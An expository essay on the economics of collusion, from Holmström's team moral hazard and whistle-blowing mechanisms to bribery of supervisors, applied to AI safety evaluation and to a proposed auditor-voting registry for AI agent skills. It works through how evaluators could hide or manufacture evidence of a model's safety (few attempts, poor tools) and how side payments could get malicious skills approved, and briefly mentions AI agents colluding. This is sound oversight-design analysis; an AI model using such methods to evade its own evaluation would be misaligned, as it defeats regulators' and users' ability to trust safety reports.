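Bengt Holmström set out the standard problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose two partners, Beth and Sam, produce something together, and neither can see how hard the other works. Beth puts in effort b at a cost of b²/2, and Sam puts in effort s at a cost of s²/2. Their output is b + s, which anyone can measure.

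Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output but costs more than the last. The marginal cost reaches 1 when effort reaches 1, so in the first best both parties put in 1. Together they produce 2 at a cost of 0.5 each, which leaves a surplus of 1.

If they share the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. Together they produce 1 at a cost of 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75.

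No other way of dividing the output gets them to the first best. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, gives a full proof, and the example shows the idea. Suppose both are supposed to put in 1, but output turns out to be 1.9. Either of them could have caused this by putting in 0.9, which saves 0.095 in effort. Beth's pay must fall by at least 0.095 to deter her, and Sam's must fall by at least as much to deter him, because nobody knows which of them put in less. Their pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19 in total, but if they divide everything they produce, it can fall by only 0.1, the amount of output missing.

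The same reasoning rules out any total effort above 1, as long as both partners do some work and neither chooses an effort at random. A surplus of 0.75 is then the best they can do.

The partners could agree to destroy the output whenever it falls short, but once it did, they would rather share it. So they bring in a *budget breaker*, a third party that does no work and takes money out of the team. Each partner gets 1 if output is at least 2, and otherwise the third party takes everything. If Sam puts in 1, Beth ends up with 0.5 if she also puts in 1, and with zero or less if she puts in less than 1. Both putting in 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and the third party then receives nothing.

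The contract only weakly implements the first best, because there are other equilibria. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither will do the work of two for a payment of 1. They could also settle on an uneven split, such as 1.2 and 0.8, which reaches the target at a higher total cost.

### When a team can manage without an outsider

The difficulty is that output is a single number, such as 1.9, that either partner could have caused. *Joint Production in Teams* studies output with several measurable dimensions. If each of n members chooses a single level of effort and output has more than n/(n - 1) dimensions, the team can almost always divide all its output among its members and still work efficiently. Two partners would need three dimensions, and a larger team would need only two.

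The likely reason is that, with enough measures, for any bad result there is at least one member who could not have caused it alone. That member is clearly innocent and can receive the others' fines. The best scheme of this kind also discourages collusion, so a designer should look for more things to measure before looking for a third party.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a budget breaker doesn't always restore the first best when the members dislike risk. But such a team can instead use what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members except one when output is low, so the money can stay in the team. If a lottery decides who escapes, every member has reason to fear it, much as the risk-averse buyer and seller feared a coin toss. Like the buyer and seller, the members would also have reason to call it off before the draw.

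### A secret deal to miss the target

A third-party budget breaker earns nothing when the team succeeds and a great deal when it narrowly fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this gives the budget breaker its own moral hazard problem.

Suppose the third party secretly promises Beth 1.5 if output comes to 1.99. She puts in 0.99 instead of 1, the team misses its target, and the third party takes the 1.99. After the cost of her effort, Beth ends up with about 1.01 instead of 0.5, and the third party keeps 0.49. Sam has spent 0.5 on effort and gets nothing. Beth and the third party together gain almost exactly 1, which is the payment Sam has lost. If Sam expects such a deal, he won't work.

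This deal is easier to enforce than the buyer's deal with the charity. The charity's kickback had to depend on what the buyer had said in private, but the payment to Beth depends only on output, which any judge can check.

Eswaran and Kotwal used the problem to explain why budget-breaking schemes are less common than active monitoring, even though these schemes would save the cost of supervision. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when such cheating is possible and designed a payment scheme meant to give the third party no reason to cheat.

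Baliga and Sjöström are less hopeful about schemes that depend on output alone. Their Theorem 3 covers every contract without messages, and it says that adding a third party never makes any new combination of efforts achievable. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any contract of this kind and the efforts it leads to. Sam can't see a deal between Beth and the third party, so his effort doesn't respond to one.
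2. Suppose a different effort by Beth would bring her and the third party more between them. The third party could offer her slightly more than she would get by refusing, on condition that output matched that effort, with a heavy fine if it didn't. She would accept, and the third party would gain.
3. In equilibrium, no such opportunity can remain. Beth must therefore already be choosing the effort that is best for the two of them together.
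4. Now remove the third party and give its share of the output to Beth. Her interests are the same as the pair's were, so she chooses the same effort. Sam's pay hasn't changed, so he does too.

A contract with a third party therefore achieves nothing that Beth and Sam couldn't achieve by dividing the output between themselves, and 0.75 is still the limit. The result also holds for larger teams. To do better, a scheme like Gaynor's would have to violate one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by sending the money to someone with whom no team member can make a secret deal.

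### Asking the third party to blow the whistle

To do better, the contract has to ask somebody something. At first there seems to be nothing to ask, because neither partner saw how hard the other worked. But the third party knows whether it made a secret deal and with whom. In Baliga and Sjöström's *whistle-blowing mechanism*, it can name Beth, name Sam or stay quiet after everyone has seen the output. The contract then pays as follows, where x is the output and F is a fixed amount:

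| Output and message | Beth | Sam | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is exactly 2, any message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other output, no name | 0 | 0 | x |
| Any other output, names Beth | -2F | F | x + F |
| Any other output, names Sam | F | -2F | x + F |

A partner whom the third party names pays 2F, half to the third party and half to the other partner. Colluders can pass the third party's half back, so only the half they lose to the other partner deters collusion.

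Suppose F is 1, and Beth and the third party make their deal again. Beth puts in 0.99, and the third party then names her. Sam gets 1, as he would have if the team had hit its target, and the third party has 2.99. Beth has paid 2 and spent 0.49 on effort. She would need all of the third party's 2.99 to get back to 0.50, so the deal can't make both of them better off.

More generally, after such a betrayal the two have at most 1.5 - F between them. Without a deal they would have had 0.5, all of it Beth's, so an F of at least 1 removes any joint gain.

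The third party names its own partner because it gets F more by doing so than by staying quiet. A side contract that punished it for naming her would prevent this. But if the original messages and payments are secret, the colluders' judge can't reliably find out whom the third party named, for the same reason that the judge couldn't find out what the buyer had reported. Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 4 states that, for a suitable F, the mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody makes a secret deal and both partners put in the efficient effort. They add that extra rules can remove the bad equilibria, as in the case of the buyer and seller.

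The published proof needs a small repair where it has the third party stay quiet when there is no deal. If one partner shirks alone, the third party would gain F by naming someone, and the shirker could hope that it would name the other partner. The proof works if a third party without a deal is equally likely to name either partner. A partner who shirks alone then loses F/2 on average, as well as the payment of 1.

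The third party can't use its message against a team that hits the target exactly, because the message then has no effect. The third party has more power once output has fallen short. Felli and Hortala-Vallve point out that colluders can use rewards for whistle-blowing to blackmail each other.

### Why the third party must be indifferent

The third party gets the same amount whether it names Beth or Sam. Bull explains that the designer can't change this because, if the third party got more for naming Beth, it would name her whatever had happened. Sam could then make a deal with the third party, shirk, and let Beth take the blame.

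The mechanism therefore relies on the third party choosing to betray its partner when blaming an innocent person would pay just as much. Bull remarks that this doesn't fit the common view that colluders don't "rat" on each other.

If the third party is loyal to Beth, the mechanism makes Sam worse off. When F is 1, Beth puts in 0.99, the third party names Sam, and Sam pays 2. Beth gets 1 and the third party gets 2.99. After subtracting Beth's effort, they have 3.50 between them instead of 0.50, so their joint gain is 3, compared with 1 under the simple budget-breaking contract.

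The pair don't need much confidence in each other to try the deal. Betrayal costs them F - 1 jointly, and loyalty brings them 1 + 2F. With F at 1, betrayal costs them almost nothing, so even a small chance of loyalty makes the deal worthwhile. With F at 2, the chance of loyalty has to be more than 1 in 6. Larger values of F raise this threshold, but never above 1 in 3. Under the disagreement fine, the buyer needed at least an even chance that the charity would keep its word, so the whistle-blowing mechanism gives less protection against collusion between friends.

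Bull describes an alternative for partners who can see each other's effort. When output falls short, each partner names the one who shirked. If Beth and Sam name the same person, that person pays 1 to the other partner and 1 to the third party. If they disagree, each pays the third party more than that total of 2, say 3. If Beth shirked and expects Sam to say so, she does best to admit it. A deal with the third party for a refund doesn't change this, as long as the refund can't depend on what she said.

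This version doesn't need the third party to betray anyone, but it again allows a false consensus. If Beth shirked and both partners name Sam, Sam would lose another 1 by switching to the truth. Bull doesn't regard multiple equilibria as a problem in general. A designer who does would have to add something like the integer game, with its drawbacks.

### Deals that depend on messages or payments

Both of these mechanisms fail if a side contract can depend on the original messages. Bull proves in Theorem 1 that the third party is then useless, however elaborate the original contract. In his formal model the partners can see each other's effort, which makes it easiest to design a contract that identifies who was to blame, and he says that the result extends easily to hidden effort. One partner can make a deal with the third party before the work starts, and any group can make a deal about what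 to say once the output is known.

The proof treats Beth and the third party as one person. Their side contract fines whichever of them sends a message other than the one they agreed on, so both send it. Now suppose again that the target is 2 and output is 1.9:

1. If Beth was to blame, she has saved 0.095 in effort, and the team has lost 0.1 in output. Beth and the third party gain if Sam's pay falls by more than 0.005, so it must not fall by more than that.
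2. If Sam was to blame, he has saved 0.095. His pay must fall by at least that much to deter him.
3. The contract must therefore pay Sam more when Beth was to blame than when he was. Output is 1.9 in both cases, so only the messages can tell them apart.
4. Suppose the messages conflict, with Beth and the third party blaming Sam and Sam blaming Beth. If Beth was to blame, she and the third party are lying and must not gain by it. Sam must then get at least as much as he would if everyone had blamed her.
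5. If Sam was to blame, he is the one lying. He must then get no more than he would if everyone had blamed him.
6. Both conditions apply to the same payment, because the messages are the same. Sam's pay when Beth was to blame can therefore be no higher than his pay when he was, which contradicts step 3.

The limit on contracts between the buyer and seller came from the same argument. Adding a third party was supposed to get around that limit, but once the third party and Beth can act as one person, there are only two sides again.

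Keeping the messages secret is not enough to prevent collusion if the payments are visible. Under the whistle-blowing mechanism, anyone who sees the payments can tell whom the third party named, since Beth pays 2 if it named her and receives 1 if it named Sam. The side contract could make the third party owe Beth 10 whenever she pays the 2, so it would name Sam. Under Bull's alternative, Beth could shirk and blame Sam, and the third party could refund the 3 she paid and give her a share of Sam's payment.

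Bull's Theorem 2 shows that the same result holds regardless of who sends the relevant messages. Any scheme that deters both partners from colluding must pay them differently depending on who was to blame. If a judge can see those payments, a side contract can depend on them.

These results don't contradict Theorem 4, because they assume the colluders' judge can see more. In the abstract of the 2012 published version, Bull presents his view of side contracts as complementing Baliga and Sjöström's. The records the original contract leaves determine which result applies.

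### What the colluders' judge can see

| What a side contract can depend on | Does the original contract use messages? | Can a third party help the team? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because side contracts are impossible | No | Yes, with a simple output target | *Moral Hazard in Teams* |
| Output | No | No | Baliga and Sjöström, Theorem 3 |
| Output and what the colluders tell their own judge | Yes, in secret | Yes, if the third party would betray its partner | Baliga and Sjöström, Theorem 4 |
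| Output and the original messages | Yes | No | Bull, Theorem 1 |
| Output and the original payments | Yes, in secret | No | Bull, Theorem 2 |

The second row describes a bonus scheme that depends on a production or sales target and does not require anyone to report information. The designer should find out who keeps the money when the team misses the target. If that person can talk to the team members, a run of results just below the target is a warning sign, because colluders who miss it on purpose want to give up as little output as possible.

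Receipts and recordings make messages visible, as they did for the buyer and the charity. Even an email to a compliance office would let the third party prove whom it named. An unrecorded interview would leave the colluders without that proof, though the payments might still reveal whom the third party named.

If a court publishes its rulings, a team belongs in the last row even if the hearing was closed, and Bull points out that court decisions are usually public. The same is true if a regulator announces its penalties. Publication helps outsiders hold a regulator to account, but it also helps colluders enforce their deals. A designer who wants accountability without helping colluders would have to publish something less specific, such as the total of all fines in a year.

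Bank transfers, company accounts and a charity's list of donations can reveal payments too. Baliga and Sjöström's judge avoids this by passing on cash without a receipt, and Baliga and Sjöström note that this method could also reward whistle-blowers secretly. A firm that has to account for its spending could hardly use it. Sam might also reveal the payment, because he will probably complain or sue if he has worked honestly and still has to pay 2. Beth could then show his complaint to the colluders' judge as proof that the third party kept its side of the deal.

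If none of these records can stay secret, the designer can try to move the team towards the first row by making secret deals harder to arrange. One way is to keep the simple output target and draw the recipient at random from a long list afterwards, as with the disagreement fine. If Beth narrowly missed the target, she would lose her own payment of 1 and could get back at most 1.99, so she would need secret deals with about half the people on the list. If she shirked more, she would save more effort but still need deals with over 40% of them.

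## When both informed parties agree on a false report

In the secret deals discussed so far, the victim knew the truth and could object. But a false safety report harms outsiders who never saw the test. In the example, the false report brings the developer 100, which the developer can share with the evaluator.

Suppose each of them owes a fine of 200 if their reports differ. Together they end up with the following:

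| Reports on a dangerous AI model | Developer and evaluator together |
|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 100 |
| Both say "dangerous" | 0 |
| The reports differ | -400 |

Raising the fine to 2,000 changes only the last row, which the two can avoid by talking beforehand.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, use a similar cross-check, in which only one of the two reporters pays a penalty when their reports conflict. They note that it has the same limit, because reporters who coordinate never send conflicting reports.

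Baliga and Sjöström could ignore this problem because their first best maximizes the total payoff of the two people who report, so no shared lie can make both better off. The regulator, however, also counts the harm to the public.

### The principal, the supervisor and the agent

Economists usually analyse this kind of coalition with a model that goes back to Tirole. A principal employs an agent, who knows more about the work than the principal, and a supervisor, who watches the agent and reports to the principal. The agent's productivity may be high or low, and the supervisor sometimes obtains evidence of which it is. A highly productive agent wants to pass off an easy job as a hard one, so he will pay the supervisor to hide the evidence. To prevent this, the principal must offer the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it.

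In the AI example, the regulator is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

The supervisor in Tirole's model can hide evidence but can't forge it. Economists call such evidence *hard*, whereas *soft* information can be misreported in either direction. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft.

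Safety tests produce both hard and soft evidence. A record of an AI model completing a dangerous task is hard evidence if the regulator can rerun the test. The evaluator can delete that record but can't create one for an AI model that lacks the ability. A record of failures is much softer, because an evaluator can make a capable AI model fail by giving it few attempts or poor tools. So the evaluator can hide evidence of danger and manufacture evidence of safety, and both help a developer who wants to release a dangerous AI model.

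### How much it takes to make honesty pay

The regulator can reward the evaluator for an adverse report and fine both parties if it later discovers that they lied. Let R be the reward, p the probability of discovery, and FD and FE the fines on the developer and the evaluator. Suppose the AI model is dangerous and both parties know it.

1. If they report the danger, the developer gets nothing and the evaluator gets R. Together they have R.
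2. If they hide it, the developer gains 100, and they expect to pay p × FD and p × FE. Together they have 100 - p(FD + FE).
3. They have nothing to gain from lying if the first total is at least as large as the second, which means that R + p(FD + FE) must be at least 100.

The bribe leads to the same condition. The evaluator will lie for any bribe above R + p × FE, and the developer will pay any bribe below 100 - p × FD. No bribe suits both if R + p × FE is at least 100 - p × FD. This calculation assumes the two care only about expected money and will make any deal that benefits them both. It also assumes the developer keeps the 100 if the regulator discovers the lie. If not, FD includes the lost gain.

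With p at 0.1, some combinations work out as follows:

| Reward | Developer's fine | Evaluator's fine | R + p(FD + FE) | Joint gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only the sum of the two fines matters, as long as both parties can pay. Each unit of reward has the same effect as ten units of fines, because the parties expect to pay only a tenth of any fine. But the regulator must pay the reward every time an evaluator honestly reports a danger, while nobody pays a fine if everyone is honest.

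The reward has to come from outside the coalition. Suppose the developer must pay the evaluator 40 for an adverse report. The evaluator still won't lie for less than 50, but the developer now saves 40 by avoiding the adverse report, so it will pay up to 90 for the lie instead of 50. The reward cancels out within the coalition, and the condition becomes p(FD + FE) ≥ 100. Splitting each reward equally among ten developers would remove most of the problem, since the developer under test would pay only 4 of the 40. Funding the rewards from a levy that each developer owes regardless of its evaluator's report would remove the problem entirely.

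Penalizing a party when an honest report goes against it makes collusion harder to prevent, unlike penalizing a false report. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study auditors who report on a manager to the shareholders. They find that a larger punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high, but maximum deterrence is not optimal. In the AI example, suppose the regulator also fined the developer 50 whenever an evaluator reported a danger. Hiding the danger would then be worth 150 to the developer, and the reward would have to rise from 40 to 90.

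The evaluator might also agree not to run the decisive test. Bac and Kucuksenel distinguish this kind of deal, made before the test, from a deal to hide its result. If the test costs 2 and one AI model in 20 is dangerous, skipping it saves 40 for every dangerous model missed, so the rewards and fines must add up to 140 instead of 100. This calculation fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. The fines must also apply to an evaluator who did not test and so never learned the truth.

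Many evaluators would presumably refuse a bribe anyway, but the regulator can't tell which. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that the regulator therefore has to reward the honest ones too, and that it may be better off tolerating some collusion. If four evaluators in five are incorruptible, a reward of 40 for every dangerous AI model prevents a false report on one in five of those models. The reward is worth paying if a false report does more than 200 of harm, as it does in the example, but it might not be for a minor hazard.

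### False alarms and extortion

A reward for adverse reports also gives an evaluator an incentive to call a safe AI model dangerous. An evaluator that does so gains 40, and the developer loses 100.

If the regulator pays only for hard evidence, such as a dangerous task that it can get the AI model to repeat, the evaluator can't collect a reward for a false alarm. If the regulator accepts softer evidence, the developer can demand a second test, and will want to because it stands to lose 100. If second tests expose 80% of false alarms and the evaluator then loses its reward, a false alarm earns the evaluator only 8 on average. A fine of just over 10 for each exposed false alarm would make raising them unprofitable. False alarms are easier to deter than false reassurance because they harm the developer, who knows they are false.

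However, rewards can't replace discovery. If the evidence is soft and nobody checks the reports, then whether the AI model is safe or dangerous, the developer and the evaluator say "safe" when R is below 100, and say "dangerous" and share the reward when R is above 100. Their report is informative about the AI model only if a false report is more likely to lead to a fine than a true one.

The evaluator can also threaten a false alarm to demand money from the developer for reporting truthfully that an AI model is safe. If there is no second test, the threat is credible because the evaluator gets 40 by carrying it out. An honest report brings the two 100 together, while a false alarm brings them only the evaluator's 40. If they split the extra 60 equally, the evaluator gets 70 and the developer gets 30.

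Extortion weakens the developer's incentive to build safe AI models. Suppose the developer can make a dangerous AI model safe at a cost of 50. Without extortion, doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 100, which more than covers the cost. With extortion, the developer would gain only 30, so it would not spend the 50. A payment meant to make reports honest has therefore caused the hold-up problem again.

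Mookherjee and Tsumagari study cases where supervisors and agents can both make such threats. In the ordinary theory of collusion, the two report independently if one of them refuses a deal. With extortion, either can commit in advance to a report that will hurt the other for refusing. Mookherjee and Tsumagari suggest that people who often work together could make such threats credible through their reputations, and give the example of a close-knit trade of kitchen fitters and the brokers who advise customers on costs. Evaluators and developers who meet year after year might be in a similar position.

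In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's formal model, the agent supplies a product and knows what it costs to make. The supervisor gets an imperfect signal of that cost, which the agent also sees. They prove that if the agent has at least as much bargaining power as the supervisor, the principal gains nothing by hiring her. Because the agent knows everything the supervisor knows, he can hold her to a fixed minimum and keep the rest. The two then send whichever report brings them the most money, and that report does not depend on her signal.

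A supervisor with more bargaining power than the agent can be useful because she knows less than he does. She can't tell exactly how much he would be willing to give up, so the deals she offers him don't always get the most out of the principal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari give conditions under which a principal buying a single indivisible item benefits from hiring her. The benefit shrinks to nothing as the supervisor and agent approach equal bargaining power. The principal is always worse off than it would be with bribery alone.

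They connect this to reforms in India and Italy that stopped organisations from choosing their own auditors. But their formal model doesn't include later discovery or fines for false reports. Where these exist, as in the AI example, the condition above still determines whether a lie produces any gain, and bargaining power affects who gets it.

A developer could also use the cross-check to extort the evaluator, by announcing that it will say "safe" whatever she reports. With a disagreement fine of 200, an evaluator who honestly reports "unsafe" would then collect 40 and pay 200. Mookherjee and Tsumagari deal with a similar threat by giving the supervisor an extra message that guarantees her a minimum payment. A regulator could more simply drop the disagreement fine.

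### A second evaluator

Raising p reduces the reward the regulator has to pay. With fines of 500 and 100 and no reward, the regulator needs to discover one lie in six instead of one in ten. If it relies on inspections that cost 30 and always reveal the truth, checking one in six "safe" reports costs 2 more per report than checking one in ten. A reward of 40 costs the same on average if about one AI model in 20 is dangerous. If a larger share of models is dangerous, the extra inspections are cheaper than the reward.

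*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* reaches a similar conclusion about companies. In its model, internal auditors cost nothing but can collude, while external auditors are expensive but can't. The best contract may use the internal auditors routinely and send in the external ones at random.

If the second evaluator can also take a bribe, the fines give the developer and the first evaluator a reason to offer one. Once the first report is filed, exposure would cost them 600 together, so they would pay the second evaluator up to 600 to keep quiet. To outbid them, the regulator would have to give him all of the fines, and he would then have a strong reason to make false accusations. A safer approach would be to make the second bribe hard to arrange by choosing the second evaluator at random and not announcing the visit.

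Two evaluators could also test every AI model from the start, and an adverse report from either would block the release. The developer would then have to bribe both. If each evaluator faced a fine of 100, the expected fines would total 70, and a reward of 15 each would be enough. The regulator would pay 30 in rewards instead of 40, but somebody would have to pay for testing every model twice.

### Giving one of them a reason to confess

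Competition authorities break up cartels by promising leniency to the first member who confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review such programmes in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* to find ways to stop AI agents from colluding with each other. They describe a European cartel of truck manufacturers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros, and other members got smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

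For example, a false safety report might carry fines of 500 for the developer and 100 for the evaluator, with a bribe of 30 to the evaluator and no reward for confessing. Each party expects to gain 20 from the false report. If the evaluator confesses, it escapes its fine but forfeits the bribe, so it gains nothing. It therefore keeps quiet unless it fears that the developer will confess first, because it would then lose the bribe and pay 100. Leniency alone thus allows both a silent outcome and a race to confess, depending on what each party expects the other to do.

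A reward for confessing makes silence harder to maintain. It would have to exceed 40, because the developer could raise the bribe to 50, which leaves the evaluator with 40 after its expected fine. This is the same amount as the reward for an adverse report, but the regulator pays the confession reward only if somebody has lied. However, an evaluator who gets 40 for confessing and nothing for honesty may want to file a false report first. To prevent this, the regulator could require proof of a bribe, which the evaluator can't get unless the developer has offered one.

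Employees can confess too. If five people know about the deal and each could claim a reward, the developer has to outbid all five rewards, so a reward of just over 8 each would be enough. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence from US financial regulation that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

Unequal penalties for the payer and the recipient of a bribe can have a similar effect. Whether a deal is profitable in advance depends only on the sum of the fines, but how the fines are split affects who is willing to report the deal afterwards. A developer who has paid 70 to get a truthful "safe" report is a victim of extortion. If the law exempts the payer and refunds the bribe, the developer can wait for the report, complain and recover its 70. An evaluator who foresees this has no reason to demand the money.

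The same exemption would do little against a false "safe" report, because a developer who exposed it would also lose the release. It would be better to exempt the evaluator, which has no release to lose, but only if it confesses. If the evaluator were exempt even when it kept quiet, its fine would no longer deter anything, and the reward for an adverse report would have to rise from 40 to 50. The regulator also has to retest the AI model after a complaint, because whom it should exempt depends on whether the report was true.

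### Keeping the evaluator's reward secret

A developer who doesn't know the evaluator's reward can't tell how large a bribe to offer. Mookherjee and Tsumagari attribute this idea to Ortner and Chassang's *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), in which the principal randomises the supervisor's pay and keeps it secret from the agent.

With fines of 500 and 100, suppose the regulator secretly sets the reward at either 0 or 40, with equal probability. An evaluator whose reward is 0 will lie for just over 10, leaving the developer a gain of almost 40. An evaluator whose reward is 40 will refuse that offer and report it. If attempted bribery costs the developer 40, offering just over 10 has an expected gain of about zero. Offering 50 would persuade almost any evaluator but leave the developer with nothing. The average reward is 20, half of what would be needed if the developer knew the reward. Choosing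 from a wider range of rewards could lower the average to about 12.

The saving disappears if the evaluator can show its contract to the developer. An evaluator with no reward would want to do so, because the developer might then offer a bribe it would otherwise be afraid to offer. Attar and colleagues' mediator had the same weakness when the worker could prove what she had reported. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tell the evaluator its reward without giving it proof that it could show to anyone else.

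Public bodies may not be able to use secret pay. Mookherjee and Tsumagari rule it out in their work because procurement and regulatory contracts are commonly public.

### A scheme that assumes the bribe is small

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry called SIGIL for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe. The registry admits a skill if "safe" gets at least 60% of the votes, weighted by the auditors' reputations. In the simulation, an auditor with a full reputation earns 0.56 credits for voting with the majority and loses 1.12 for voting against it.

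Shen and colleagues conclude that honest voting is the only equilibrium. In their proof, a developer bribes a single auditor while the other 19 vote honestly, and they assume that a rational developer would offer less than the auditor stands to lose. But the most a rational developer would pay depends on what the approval is worth to it. The penalty is twice the basic reward, which is based on the length of the skill and the cost of auditing it, not on how much someone could steal with a malicious skill.

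A developer with more to gain could bribe three auditors out of five. If all five have equal reputations, three votes are enough for approval. The bribed auditors then collect the majority's rewards, while the two honest ones lose 1.12 credits each. The reward doesn't deter the three from taking the bribe, because they would have earned the same amount for an honest majority verdict. They still risk a later audit overturning the approval, in which case each would lose 1.12 credits and 30 reputation points out of a possible 1,000. With p at 0.1, the expected loss is about a third of a credit for all three combined, and an auditor can earn back the reputation points with two good votes.

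The developer might not have to pay at all. SIGIL publishes each auditor's vote, so a side contract can depend on it. Suppose the developer credibly promises 1.70 credits to any auditor who votes "safe" and ends up in the minority:

| The other auditors' verdict | Voting "safe" | Voting "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.56 | -1.12 |
| "Unsafe" | 1.70 - 1.12 = 0.58 | 0.56 |

If we ignore later audits and reputation, each auditor now does better by voting "safe", whatever the others do. The skill therefore passes unanimously, and the developer owes nothing.

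A later reversal does not fully compensate honest dissenters either. If three auditors approved a malicious skill, they forfeit a total of 3.36 credits. The two dissenters split 40% of this, so each receives 0.67 after losing 1.12. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and add a reputation bonus.

Shen and colleagues also state that they assume an honest majority, and they simulate committees in which up to 40% of the auditors are malicious. But a developer who can bribe auditors chooses how many of them will be dishonest. If a false approval is worth 100 credits and the regulator or a rival exposes one lie in ten, the penalty for each of three bribed auditors would have to be at least 333 credits instead of 1.12. Penalties that large would also punish auditors for honest mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, merely doubling the penalty makes an auditor who is right 80% of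 the time lose about 65 credits over 600 rounds.

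## Setting fines when information is noisy or wealth is limited

A disagreement fine is easy to defend when both parties know the state, because honest reports then always match. But safety tests are sometimes wrong, so honest reports can differ. Suppose two evaluators test the same AI model independently and report separately to the regulator, and each test is right 95% of the time. Their results differ when exactly one test is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. If each evaluator is fined 200 when their reports differ, two honest evaluators would each pay 19 per AI model on average.

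The regulator could raise the evaluators' fees by 19 to offset this. But errors also change what an evaluator gains by lying, and the doubts here are much larger than the tiny ones that undermine the challenge contract.

### When danger is rare

Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, a test correctly flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones, for a total of 140. A second test will flag 95% of those 95 and 5% of those 45, or 92.5 on average. An evaluator whose test flags a model should therefore expect the other test to agree with probability 92.5/140 = 0.66.

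Suppose reporting "safe" brings an evaluator 10, perhaps because the developer will hire it again. Let a be the chance that the other evaluator reports danger, and F the disagreement fine. An evaluator that has found danger expects to pay (1 - a)F if it says so and aF if it hides the result. Honesty is better only if (2a - 1)F is at least 10.

| Share of AI models that are dangerous | Chance that the other test also finds danger | Fine needed to deter hiding it |
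|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.905 | About 12.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.66 | About 31 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.50 | No fine is enough |
| 1 in 50 | 0.30 | No fine is enough |

In the last row, the fine gives an evaluator that has found danger more reason to hide it. The other evaluator will probably say "safe", so saying "safe" too lowers the first evaluator's expected fine from 0.70F to 0.30F. A fine of 200 would add about 80 to the 10 that evaluator already gains by lying.

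The flat fine stops working when the share of dangerous AI models falls to the tests' error rate, which is 5% here, so more accurate tests help. If each test were right 99% of the time and one model in 50 were dangerous, the other test would confirm a finding of danger with probability 0.67, and a fine of about 30 would be enough.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in online ratings. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she won't report the bad experience if the site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer.

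### Payments scaled to the other report

The regulator can still make use of the second test, because an evaluator's own result changes what it expects from the other. With one AI model in 50 dangerous, an evaluator that has found danger thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will report danger. An evaluator that has found none puts the chance at only 5%. The regulator can turn this difference into a bet:

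1. An evaluator that reports "dangerous" pays and receives nothing.
2. An evaluator that reports "safe" receives 2.1 if the other also reports "safe", and pays 39 if the other reports "dangerous".

An honest evaluator breaks even on average, whichever result it gets. When it reports "safe", its expected gain of 0.949 × 2.1 is almost the same as its expected loss of 0.051 × 39. An evaluator that hides a danger loses 0.301 × 39 - 0.699 × 2.1 = 10.3 on average, which is more than the 10 it gains by hiding it.

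This kind of bet comes from auction theory. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out when a seller can design an auction that earns as much on average as if he knew what each bidder was willing to pay. The bidders in their model have information about each other that the seller lacks.

*Scoring rules*, a more familiar way to reward forecasts, also make honesty the best choice, but they give the regulator less control over what honest people pay. These rules, which Miller and colleagues use, reward a forecaster for the probability it gave to what happened. The regulator works out the probabilities that one evaluator's report implies for the other's report, then scores them against what the other evaluator reports. If the regulator uses a logarithmic rule with payments large enough to outweigh the gain of 10, honest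 evaluators pay an average of 19 when they find danger and 6.3 when they don't, which gives them a reason to avoid looking for danger. *Elicitability* (2025) says Crémer and McLean did not use a standard scoring rule because of this lack of control over average payments.

The regulator could also pay evaluators more when they agree on an unusual result. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule called the *peer truth serum*, which pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the result is. Here 6.8% of test results are "dangerous", so the regulator could pay 40 when both evaluators report danger and 2.9 when both report safety. An evaluator that has found danger then expects just over 12 whether it reports the danger or hides it and receives 10 from the developer. Slightly larger payments from the regulator would make honesty strictly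 better.

However, an evaluator that always said "dangerous" without testing would win the 40 in 6.8% of cases, while an honest one would win it in only 2%. Always saying "dangerous" would pay less on average, but Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who cares mainly about the largest prize might still prefer it. They suggest letting the score determine the chance of winning one fixed prize, so that everyone wants the highest average score, but payments then depend more on luck and less on the quality of the work.

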